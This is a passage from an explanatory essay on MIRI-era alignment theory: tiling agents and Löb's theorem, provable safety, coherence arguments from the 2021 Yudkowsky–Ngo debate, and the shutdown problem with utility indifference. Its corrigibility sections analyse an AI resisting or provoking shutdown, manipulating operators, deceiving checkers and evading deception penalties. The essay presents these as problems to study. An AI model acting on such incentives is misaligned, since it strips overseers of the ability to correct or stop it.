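$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000. If the AI proves each rewrite correct from the same axioms, the risks no longer pile up. Either the axioms are sound and every rewrite has the property that the AI proved, or they are unsound and every rewrite is in doubt.

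Yudkowsky wanted the AI to prove things about its own changes, a much narrower aim than proving that the AI will be good for the world. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, came closer to the popular reading in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He compared safe AI to autopilot software, where engineers want certain guarantees about how the system can behave, though he called the analogy imperfect.

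In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein thought an AI might need to use something like formal verification before it changed itself in a dangerous way, even if it did most of its reasoning less strictly. But their main reason for doing mathematics was to understand the problem, and *MIRI's Approach* illustrates this with probability theory. A program that learns by Bayes' rule multiplies its initial probability for each hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence. If the initial probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the program observes, so the program can never learn that the hypothesis is true. An engineer who knows the theory can look for such zeros in advance and find a flaw that tests might miss, though this doesn't prove the program safe.

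In the rocket dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, Beth gives another reason to be precise. Designers with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can always answer that their rocket won't have the problem she describes. If they state their idea precisely, somebody can show them a particular situation in which the design doesn't do what they expected, and they can try to repair it. Beth wants to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99 percent to 100.

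So the common belief was mostly wrong about MIRI's research from 2014 on. It had more basis in what Yudkowsky had written before that.

### An agent that has to trust its successor

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might never design a superintelligence directly, and might instead build a moderately capable AI that goes on to build a better one. The outcome would then depend on how well the first AI reasons about the second. The first AI can't work out in advance what its successor will do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It has to reason about the successor in general terms, and Fallenstein and Soares treated this kind of reasoning as a research problem of its own in *Vingean Reflection*.

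Imagine an agent A that runs a dam. It reasons in a formal system $T$, a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and describes the dam. A opens a gate or starts a pump only if it has proved in $T$ that the action is safe. Now A considers handing control to B, a faster program that can find longer proofs. B follows the same rule with the same system $T$. A will approve B only if it can prove in $T$ that B's actions will be safe, and the natural argument is short:

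1. B takes an action only if there is a proof in $T$ that the action is safe.
2. If there is a proof in $T$ that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does is safe.

A can establish step 1 by reading B's program. Step 2 looks too obvious to need an argument, but A has to prove it inside $T$. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$, and $T \vdash \varphi$ for the fact that it does. Step 2 then has the form $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, where $\varphi$ is "this action is safe". The logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s that

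$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

In other words, $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can prove anyway.

The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ but does not prove $\varphi$. Let $U$ be $T$ with the extra axiom "$\varphi$ is false". Since $T$ does not prove $\varphi$, $U$ is consistent. $U$ proves that $\varphi$ is false, so by $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ it also proves that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of $U$, and $U$ is strong enough to prove the equivalence. So $U$ proves its own consistency, which Gödel's result rules out. Hence $T$ must prove $\varphi$.

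Suppose B could either open the spillway fully, which is safe, though proving it takes a million lines, or blow up the dam, which is not safe. To trust B about the spillway, A must prove step 2 for the spillway. Any such proof converts into a proof that opening the spillway is safe, so A saves little by relying on B.

The problem is worse with the explosives. If $T$ proves only true things, it does not prove that blowing up the dam is safe, so A can never prove step 2 for that action. Even if A has already proved that blowing up the dam is unsafe, it would still have to rule out that $T$ also proves it safe, which amounts to proving that $T$ is consistent. A therefore rejects B, even though B would never blow up the dam.

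As a partial solution, A can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if A's own system is strong enough to prove the weaker one sound. But that successor can approve only something weaker still, so an agent that starts with 100 such levels can have a line of at most 100 successors. Each must trust less than its parent, though the point was to make them more capable. MIRI's researchers wanted an agent that could approve another with the same system, and so on indefinitely. They called this the tiling agents problem, because the agents would repeat like identical tiles across a floor. Beth's cannonball, which keeps returning to its starting position, represents this problem.

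Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that the difficulty might seem to come from using formal logic, since a practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. They replied that many of the same obstacles had appeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic, and that toy models had led to partial solutions. MIRI later announced plans by Fallenstein and her colleague Ramana Kumar to build toy agents inside a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. By 2018 Soares said he had found a solution to the original tiling problem. He expected the paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but gave no details of the solution.

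The example adds to our understanding by showing that a sensible-sounding rule can be unusable. Most people would think "approve a successor only if you can prove it safe" was strict but workable until they tried to write the proof. An AI built from neural networks might still have no trouble making a successor, because it need not wait for a proof. Even a complete solution would not be enough to make anyone safe, because an agent could pass its definition of "safe" perfectly to every successor and the definition could be wrong.

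### Omohundro's proposal

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, did hope for proofs about real systems. Soares and Fallenstein had drawn on his earlier work about why AI systems would gather resources. He argued in *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) that people need a very convincing argument before they deploy an advanced AI, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. He thought an AI that had learned morality from rewards might be safe, but it was hard to see how anybody could become sure enough of that to use it.

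Omohundro put a more developed version of this idea to Yudkowsky in the September 2021 chat about AGI interventions. He began by saying that proofs are easy to check. MetaMath, a public library of formal mathematics, had a checker written in 500 lines of code that could rapidly verify all of its 38,000 theorems. Finding proofs is harder, but GPT-F, a fairly early prover based on a language model, could already prove 56 percent of the theorems. He expected that similar systems would soon be able to prove anything a human mathematician could prove in a day.

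People could then define limits that rule out dangerous behaviour but leave room for most useful work. They could build hardware that runs an AI program only after checking a proof that the program stays within those limits, and eventually make such hardware compulsory. Omohundro thought this would work for compiling programs and for designing proteins and even molecular machines.

Yudkowsky asked whether he was picturing AI developed 70 years later by completely different methods. Yudkowsky did not see how anyone could prove that something like MuZero was not internally trying to harm people. "What kind of theorem?" he asked. "What the heck would it say?"

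Omohundro thought these were social problems more than technical ones. He agreed that current methods were sloppy and would be dangerous if scaled up, but he expected researchers to move on from them, partly because they wasted so much computation. Besides, people could already prove things about the arithmetic in a neural network. Interval computation, which tracks the range each number could fall in, typically takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary calculation.

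The one-parameter model from the introduction to gradient descent shows what such a proof provides. After two steps of training, it computes $y = 2.92x$, so if $x$ is between 1.9 and 2.1, $y$ must be between 5.548 and 6.132. If $y$ is a dose of medicine, the proof guarantees that the program's output is in that range, but it doesn't show whether that dose would cure or poison the patient.

An anonymous participant objected, roughly, that the specifications people were proving about such computations had no connection with what the computations meant. Yudkowsky agreed, since in his view errors in the arithmetic had never been what was going to kill anyone.

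Omohundro answered that people ultimately need to constrain what a system does. To keep a robot butler from leaving the premises, engineers would need a formal description of the robot's location, the boundary of the property, the hardware and the program. He regarded this as a more careful version of what engineers already do, since every designer has some argument for why a system won't misbehave. Based on experience with mathematicians' arguments, he expected the formal version to be perhaps five times as long. He would start with very tight limits, relax them only as understanding grew, and stay well away from AI that pursues goals without constraints. He said he did not yet know how to constrain a system's use of language.

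A robot butler that never crosses the boundary can still phone a burglar and read out the alarm code. The engineers could forbid it to help burglars, but then they would need a formal definition of helping that covers anything the robot might say.

Omohundro had also recommended representations of probability that are easier to interpret than neural networks. Yudkowsky replied that Omohundro was "preaching to the choir", but that better representations would not be enough. Representations that a machine had learned automatically would come without comments, match human concepts badly, and match reality inexactly. A large gap would remain between what people could prove about the system and what they wanted to be true. He allowed that this problem might be solvable, but said that nobody could dismiss it.

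Omohundro's plan works best for a tool like a compiler, where people can write down the whole requirement, which is that the translated program must behave like the original. The plan is much less convincing for proteins. A chemist can specify a molecule's shape, but whether the molecule is harmless depends on every organism it might enter. Yudkowsky thought the tasks that would save the world were more like the protein problem.

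Proof checking does solve one problem that had come up earlier in the same chat, because a 500-line checker cannot be persuaded. Another participant had suggested that people could check an AI's explanations of its designs. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could fool its readers, or manipulate them in ways they would not understand even afterwards.

### Provable safety since 2021

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark expanded on this advantage in *Provably safe systems* (2023), which they co-wrote according to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. People could therefore require even an AI they couldn't understand to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and could check the proof without knowing whether the AI was trustworthy.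 They also hoped that researchers would learn to read the insides of neural networks and describe what they found formally.

This is a better answer to Yudkowsky than the one Omohundro gave in 2021, because nobody has to prove anything about the network itself. It also avoids the difficulty in the dam example. If B supplies a proof with every action, A can check each proof without having to prove that B's proofs are trustworthy in general. The drawback is that A, or some other checker, has to stay in charge.

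The idea was still attracting researchers in 2026, when Nada Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, applied it to programs that inspect and modify themselves. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every modification should come with a proof, so that people can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. This is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted in 2008. Amin thinks that progress in verification and language models has made the subject worth revisiting, and that the method could suggest new ways to organise self-improving systems.

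Better provers do not remove the main objection, which is that a proof about an action is only as reliable as the description of the world it assumes. A proof that a protein is safe needs a model of biology and a definition of harm. If either is wrong, the AI may find an action that can be proved safe but would be disastrous, much as Rabin's attacker could trick the user instead of solving the factoring problem.

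Some critics in 2025 argued instead from the limits of computation that verification becomes infeasible as AI grows more capable, so people must hold capability back, accept risks they cannot check, or find other methods. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to verify an arbitrary finished system. It is less serious for a scheme that refuses every action that lacks a proof of safety. But that scheme will also refuse many safe actions because nobody can find the proof in time, which would give developers in a hurry a strong reason to switch it off.

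Yudkowsky's 2021 position on whether a theorem can certify a real AI as safe was the same as MIRI's earlier one. MIRI had warned that the formal specification might leave out something people care about. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Omohundro that even with a readable utility function, people would need much shakier reasoning than a proof to show that it meant what they wanted. He also pointed to a newer difficulty, the unreadable numbers inside trained networks.

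Yudkowsky did not state the other half of MIRI's old position, that an AI without proofs definitely won't work. Omohundro had given him an obvious opening to say which proofs people would need, and Yudkowsky named none, which is some evidence that he had stopped relying on the claim. He also had less reason to make it. In 2008 he had wanted proofs because he expected AI to rewrite itself, but earlier in the chat he had said that he could now imagine AI passing human level through more computing power alone, without such rewriting.

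## Whether capable AI must search for outcomes

Yudkowsky did not expect a theorem to certify a real AI as safe, but he did use mathematics to predict how a very capable one would behave. The mathematics was expected utility theory. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is how much the agent values outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action $a$. The theory's ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Few real systems do this calculation, so it is not obvious why the theory should be much help in understanding them.

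### What MIRI used expected utility for

In its older texts, MIRI used the theory mostly to pose problems, such as that of a robot that fills a cauldron. Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise, and it already assigns a probability of 0.999 to the cauldron being full. Another bucket of water would raise that probability, and therefore its expected utility, to 0.9999, so it keeps fetching buckets while the workshop floods. The example is useful even if nobody builds such a robot, because it shows that the obvious way to specify a modest task does not produce modest behaviour.

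Soares and Fallenstein used the formula in their agenda to pose a problem about decisions. To apply the formula, a program has to work out what would happen if it took each available action. But a deterministic program will take only one, and nobody had a satisfactory account of what it should assume would happen if it took the others.

The theory could also serve as a standard for good design. Suppose one part of a program spends £1 to save a minute, while another part spends a minute to save 1p. Together they lose 99p and save no time. No practical program can calculate expected utilities exactly, but an engineer who knows the theory can see that this program needs fixing. Soares had defended probability theory to Dewey on much the same grounds.

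The most ambitious use of coherence arguments was to predict what advanced AI would be like. Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems able to modify themselves would come to resemble expected-utility maximisers, because behaving otherwise would waste resources. Yudkowsky argued in his 2016 Stanford talk that coherent decisions imply a utility function.

### Sure losses

A coherence argument tries to show that if an agent's choices fit no utility function, someone could lead it into a sure loss. For example, a collector owns painting A and has £100. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and would pay £1 to make any of these exchanges. A dealer gives her B in return for A plus £1, then C for B plus £1, then A for C plus £1. She now has the painting she started with and £97. After 33 rounds she has £1 left, and she would spend that on the next exchange.

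No utility function fits her choices. The first two exchanges require $U(B) > U(A)$ and $U(C) > U(B)$, so $U(C) > U(A)$, but the third requires $U(A) > U(C)$.

A similar argument applies to probabilities. If the collector thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain, she will pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. She has spent £1.20 on two tickets that together will pay exactly £1.

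When Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed coherence on 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky gave an example with fruit. Someone pays five apples for an item on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and trades the oranges for four apples, losing an apple each time round. Yudkowsky thought that training which removes such losses makes the parts of a mind work together, though he did not claim that minds contain a table of utilities. He compared the way the parts work together to arithmetic, where a long chain of reasoning can prove a statement about every number if each step follows the rules, even though nobody can check every number.

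Critics had already questioned how much these arguments prove. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a function assigns 1 to the exact history in which the collector makes all her exchanges and 0 to every other history, her behaviour maximises it. A robot that only twitches also maximises a function of this kind. To conclude that an AI will pursue goals in the outside world, you have to assume something about its preferences, such as that it cares about money or paintings. Shah thought the theorems were not a good reason to expect AI with such goals, but that there could be other good reasons, for instance that people will want to build it.

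Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that if a system already cares about things in the world, its inconsistencies make it lose some of those things, so it has a reason to remove the inconsistencies. This is a good answer for the collector, who wants to keep her money, but it gives the twitching robot no reason to change.

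The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argued that the theorems AI safety researchers cited did not show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing something worse than they could have had. His counterexample was an agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Suppose it has no preference between a holiday in Rome and one in Oslo, and would still have none if the Rome holiday came with a £10 fee. It might swap Rome for Oslo, and then Oslo for Rome with the fee, which is worse than the Rome holiday it started with. But it can avoid this, while keeping its incomplete preferences, by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already turned down.

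Yudkowsky objected that an agent also does badly if it passes up free money, even if nobody takes any from it. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed a related objection in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treated an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a change. Suppose two changes are equally likely to come up. One gives the first member 10 points and takes 1 point from the second, and the other does the reverse. Each member vetoes the change that would hurt them, so neither happens. If the members agree beforehand to accept both, each can expect $(10 - 1)/2 = 4.5$ points. A committee that keeps making such bargains will come to act as if it had a single utility function.

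The same year, Sami Petersen proved in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses by following a suitable rule. This is compatible with Wentworth and Lorell's argument, since an agent that nobody can exploit may still gain from making its preferences complete. Whether training would push a real AI toward complete preferences depends on the bargains available to it and on how the training works. Thornley was interested in agents with incomplete preferences partly because they might accept being switched off.

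### Powerful work and how a system does it

In 2021 Yudkowsky complained about people who looked up one of the theorems, found that it assumed infinitely many choices, and concluded that it was irrelevant. Much of what he told Ngo was about how hard an AI's work would be. He thought a system succeeds at such work only to the extent that it approximates a search for actions whose outcomes score high.

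He had used the word "consequentialist" in this sense since at least 2007, when he wrote that chimpanzees could reason backwards from a reward. In the experiment he cited, each locked box contained the key to the next, and the last of five contained food. Chimpanzees could work out which of two keys started the sequence that led to the food. A squirrel cannot trace the steps from eating a nut to having offspring, but it evolved to behave as though something had traced those steps for it.

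When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed where a cat searches for outcomes, Yudkowsky would not point to one part of the brain. The cat can catch mice from many starting positions, so the whole cat is finding movements that lead to a caught mouse. Its visual cortex probably does little or no such searching. Many of its other responses may also look like simple lookups, but earlier successes and failures adjusted them. Part of the search happened earlier, as the cat learned and its ancestors evolved. This explains how a system can act purposefully without a planner inside it. It also makes the claim that capable AI must search for outcomes harder to test, because a researcher could examine every neuron and find no search without refuting it.

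Yudkowsky also asked people to imagine a malfunctioning time machine, with no brain or desires, that outputs whatever will in fact lead to more paperclips. If nanomachines that kill its programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine may well output a design for them. He had thought of something similar while writing a story in which a self-consistent time loop kills the people who built the time machine, because they would otherwise have closed it. He concluded that the danger comes from facts about which actions lead to which results, and that any strong enough search will find them.

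Soares, who wrote notes after the second session, said that the consequentialism is in the plan itself. If a plan for founding a company would make almost anyone who followed it rich, whatever competitors did, it must contain ways to notice and get around obstacles, and those would work just as well for some other purpose. Soares compared such plans to lasers, in which all the light is in step, but warned that the comparison does not tell you what outcome a plan is aimed at.

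The time machine thought experiment is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI needs emotions or a will of its own to be dangerous. But it assumes a perfect search, so it can't show that training produces such a system. Yudkowsky's car example is more relevant to training. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue cars, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He thinks a system trained to do difficult work in one area would likewise acquire much of what it needed to be dangerous in others.

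Ngo asked why gradient descent should find a strong general search when other kinds of network might score just as well. Yudkowsky replied that a difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and that training is likely to find patterns that work across all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. For example, a table of every product of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, but the multiplication method children learn at school fits on a page and also works for four-digit numbers.

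Yudkowsky made a similar point about rules. Ngo had suggested that an AI might follow something like moral rules as naturally as it pursued a goal. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. A simple goal can require very complicated behaviour because the world is complicated, and a rulebook that achieved the same results would need an enormous number of instructions for particular situations. Jaan Tallinn, who read along, thought people put up with rules because rule-followers are easier to trust, even if less competent.

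All this makes it plausible that training favours general methods when a task is varied enough, but it doesn't show how general those methods will be. Driving a red car is almost the same activity as driving a blue one, but proving theorems is much less obviously similar to manipulating people, and the car example assumes the similarity that Ngo doubted.

### The planner that handles only hypothetical problems

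Ngo proposed a system that separates planning from acting. Given a description of a situation and a goal, it would describe a plan for reaching the goal. The situation could be hypothetical, and the system would have no goal of its own in the real world. Ngo thought that such a system reasons about consequences without being a consequentialist.

Yudkowsky agreed that the idea made sense and that the system might be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he asked Ngo to imagine describing the actual world to it. The system would then be planning for reality, with no change to its internal workings. Soares raised the objection that the system only describes actions, whereas a dangerous AI carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a difference but thought one line of code could remove it.

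Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 percent of its time on the problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1 percent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. One percent of a month is about seven hours, enough time for a very capable system to finish such a thought. He also thought the AI would not divide its work that way, because a sentence in a plan is an action with consequences, whether it affects a machine or the person reading it.

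When Ngo suggested that the planner might give only a short, high-level description, Yudkowsky replied with the example of a program that just prints an instruction to Ngo to go and save the world. That program is perfectly safe because it does no useful work. Finding a plan that people could not have thought of themselves takes difficult reasoning, and he thought that reasoning was the source of the danger.

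Yudkowsky's reply is strong if people cannot judge the plan. If they can, the difference between describing a plan and carrying it out matters more than he allowed, because somebody can refuse to run the extra line of code that would carry it out. His argument therefore depends on the useful plans being ones that nobody can check, and a planner that improved modestly on human plans might not produce any of those.

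### Understanding without much pursuit of goals

Ngo hoped for AI that understands the world without being much inclined to act on it. He cited GPT-3, which could do various reasoning tasks but did little to pursue goals. Its designers had not first needed to train it to act in complicated environments, and Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if they had. An AI trained to answer questions would not share the human history of evolving in bodies, having to survive, and competing for power.

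Ngo also thought that an AI might have some skills without others that accompany them in people. An agent trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might reason well about the results but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained its long-term memory. In reply, Yudkowsky cited Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, could use about 4,000 fragments of text at a time after training on about 380 at a time. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold gain, but said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little.

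Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 mostly combined a huge number of memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that enlarging it alone would produce AGI. When accused of underestimating how much skills have in common, Ngo replied that there is also an opposite bias, since people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume any thinking creature must both see and hear.

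Yudkowsky conceded that the theorem prover Ngo had in mind might be possible, although human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He was more worried about science, which requires an AI to form hypotheses about the real world and often to plan experiments. He allowed that an AI might design nanomachines somewhat as a beaver builds dams, using specialised abilities without learning to think about people. He did not expect this, partly because no animal has evolved a specialised way to smelt iron and make itself metal claws, even though they would be useful.

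Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that shallow systems could do impressive things, but disagreed about how far such systems could go. When they resumed on 14 September, Yudkowsky gave an example of a task he thought was beyond such systems: designing a system that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. He thought this would require inventing a branch of engineering in an area where detailed simulations take too much computation for anyone to run many of them. Ngo called the task a reasonable threshold.

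Soares had already guessed that Ngo might accept most of the argument and still doubt that the world needed laser-like plans. If that is Ngo's view, his objection doesn't refute the theory of very powerful AI, but we can learn little from it about the AI that people will have in the meantime.

### The dispute over advance predictions

Ngo had doubted MIRI's theoretical outlook for years. In his 2018 essay "Realism about rationality", he described a mindset in which intelligence and rationality resemble momentum, which a simple formula defines exactly. He thought they might be more like evolutionary fitness, which is a real and useful concept, but one that nobody could define with a short formula in terms of an animal's physical traits. People who expect intelligence to be like momentum will find it natural to think that a simple theory describes intelligence in general, or that AGI will be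 an agent with something like a utility function.

Ngo returned to this worry on 14 September when discussing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and uses the gain to improve itself again. Yudkowsky had emphasised this process in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. AI then became far more capable by other means, mainly larger networks and more computing power. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky had relied too much on one powerful abstraction in 2008 and was doing so again.

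Yudkowsky answered that he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He said self-improvement could still matter once an AI was capable enough, but something else had happened first. Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes, without stating it, that nothing else will happen first, and that the argument is incorrect if this assumption is false. Yudkowsky agreed and added that people should learn to state such assumptions aloud. The concession matters for his claim about search because even a correct account of very powerful AI can be a poor guide if people get what they need from some other kind of system.

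Ngo then asked Yudkowsky what expected utility theory had correctly predicted. He thought a theory deep enough to support confident claims about AI that did not exist yet should also have helped explain things people could already check. Yudkowsky said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, consider some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He said it also predicts that somebody who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them making it. He regarded the Apollo programme as better evidence than anything in economics, because people whom evolution had shaped on the savannah had gone on to reach the Moon.

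Ngo objected that people already knew all this, and that it is easy to overestimate how well an elegant theory explains familiar facts. Yudkowsky compared his position to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone knew that beforehand, he argued, but it is still evidence for the theory, because creatures that evolution had not shaped could just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills. He also said that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, and that people who refused to draw conclusions from them would rely on some other theory without admitting it.

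Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo was applying his standard selectively. Ngo had recommended an essay by Christiano on how quickly AI would progress, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded advance predictions from the theories in it. The question was fair, but holding Christiano to the same standard would not have supplied the evidence missing for Yudkowsky's view.

Yudkowsky and Ngo continued the discussion in the comments after MIRI published the log. Yudkowsky wrote that Ngo was putting probability theory in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity, which makes claims about the physical world and which astronomers could use to predict where they would find Neptune. He saw probability theory, like calculus, as a way of reasoning. People shouldn't expect calculus alone to predict the planets' motion, but they can ask how anyone knows that the planets move as a particular piece of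 calculus describes. He thought Ngo should likewise ask how anyone knows that a real system will end up close to the abstraction of expected utility.

Ngo said he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside a few special cases. Money can be described as flowing, for example, but fluid dynamics is not a theory of the economy. George Soros could claim that all sorts of events confirmed his theory of reflexivity, which concerns how investors' beliefs affect the markets they are trying to understand. Ngo wanted advance predictions because they help distinguish a precise concept from an evocative metaphor. A clear explanation of the whole concept would be even better, but Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that he did not know how to give one.

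Yudkowsky was right that an experiment cannot confirm expected utility theory the way the discovery of Neptune confirmed Newton's theory. But the claim that training will produce systems close to the theory's ideal is about the physical world, so it needs evidence. Yudkowsky asked Ngo how anyone knows that the real thing resembles the abstraction, and he had not answered that question himself for neural networks.

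Wentworth offered the kind of advance prediction Ngo wanted. Bacteria can often turn substance A into B and B back into A, but doing both at once would waste energy. Wentworth predicted that a biologist could assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Any reaction that broke this pattern should turn out to serve a purpose nobody had noticed, and one that served no purpose would be strong evidence against the theory. Wentworth had not seen anyone test this. Ngo called it a very useful example.

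Another reader pointed to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program learns from rewards. Many of its methods use the Bellman equation, which in a simple case is

$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + V(s') \right].$$

The value of a situation $s$ is the best available total of the immediate reward $r$ and the value of the next situation $s'$. If one move earns 2 points and leads to a situation worth 5, while another earns 4 and leads to one worth 1, the first is better because its total is 7 rather than 5. DeepMind used methods of this kind to train programs that play Atari games. This is good evidence that the theory helps engineers design a learning system, but weaker evidence that a network will come to work this way when nobody designed it to.

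Wentworth also distinguished pursuing outcomes from being coherent, which participants in the conversations often conflated. He thought a system that pursues outcomes will tend to become coherent, but that it can reach its goal wastefully if it has enough resources. An AI that loses an apple on every round of trading could still do a lot of damage if it has a million apples. Thornley's and Shah's criticisms of the coherence theorems therefore do not show that an AI will be harmless, and they do little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument about difficult work.

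### From an ideal agent to a trained network

Researchers have since found some search-like behaviour inside trained networks. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves in the chess program Leela, without the separate search that normally explores those moves. In positions with a single best line of play, they could identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy. So gradient descent can produce some look-ahead, at least in a game and in a network trained on data from a program that searches.

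Ngo had asked in 2021 whether writing a poem a few words at a time counts as search. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that before their model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, it often already represented possible words to end it with. When the researchers suppressed one of those words or inserted another, the model wrote a different line. A language model trained to predict text can therefore work towards a chosen ending, though planning one line of verse is far short of steering events in the outside world.

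Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. More capable models gave answers that fit a single utility function better, and they rarely showed circular preferences. Yudkowsky's theory would predict this. But the models might have learned consistent opinions from human writing, and a model that ranks outcomes when asked does not necessarily act to bring about the ones it prefers.

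When Ngo pressed Yudkowsky for an advance prediction in 2021, Yudkowsky described an AI that is "a large blob of layers", trained until it solves many novel problems. He predicted that it would tend to give weights to features of outcomes and to possible courses of events, and would roughly multiply those weights to divide its resources between competing plans. He was predicting that gradient descent would find an approximate form of the expected utility calculation.

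The idealised model had therefore become a prediction about trained networks, but such predictions predate 2021. Taylor had already written that reasoning about consequences would probably arise inside trained components, and the broader forecast that advanced AI would resemble an expected-utility maximiser goes back at least to Omohundro. Yudkowsky shared that forecast but gave a new reason for it. Omohundro had relied on the AI noticing and correcting its own waste, whereas Yudkowsky thought training would correct it, because a pattern that solves many problems at once is easier to find than a separate trick for each. He qualified this with "by default" and said he could be wrong, but he gave Ngo no way to tell in advance how hard a problem must be before the claim holds.

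## Whether an AI can be built to accept being switched off

If a capable AI does search for actions whose outcomes score high, it will usually have a reason to stop people from switching it off. An AI that aims to make paperclips will make fewer if it is switched off. It can work this out just by understanding what the switch does, without any fear of death. In the rocket dialogue, Alfonso hoped to correct course along the way, which wouldn't work with an AI that resists correction.

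MIRI calls the property that would allow such correction corrigibility. It released its first paper on the subject, *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015), in October 2014, a few months before the workshop where it was published. Soares and Fallenstein wrote it with Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, who was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper calls an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The AI must also not deceive or manipulate them, it should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and any AI it builds must be corrigible too. The four researchers thought that failing to produce corrigible agents was reason enough to give up on a project.

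### The shutdown problem

The paper concentrates on a small part of this. An AI has a normal goal, which its programmers have written down as a utility function that may contain mistakes, and it has a shutdown button. A good design must meet at least five conditions:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
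4. Any AI or machinery that it builds also obeys the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues intended this button as a toy model of correction in general and did not expect anyone to fit it to a real AI. Simple programs already shut down on command. The problem arises when an AI understands enough to disable the shutdown code, talk its programmers out of using it, or build a successor that has no button.

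The obvious design gives the AI utility for shutting down once someone has pressed a shutdown button. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2. An AI that expects a press gains 8 by blocking the button, so it will block it if doing so loses less than 8. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 50, the AI gains 40 by getting someone to press the button, and it may behave alarmingly to frighten them into pressing it. Setting the value at exactly 10 works only while normal operation stays worth 10. If the AI wins a lottery, continuing to operate is worth more than 10, and it again has a motive to resist shutdown.

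Soares and colleagues did not favor penalties for deceiving people or blocking the shutdown button either. An AI with such a penalty still has a reason to mislead its programmers, so it will look for a way that their definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared adding a penalty to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns bread, to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an AI that never looked for a way around its programmers, even if the search was likely to fail.

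### Utility indifference

Armstrong had suggested making the AI indifferent to the button by means of a bonus that adjusts itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the AI takes an action $a$, finds out whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts again. Its utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

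where $U_N$ describes the normal goal, $U_S$ rewards shutting down properly, and the bonus is

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a].$$

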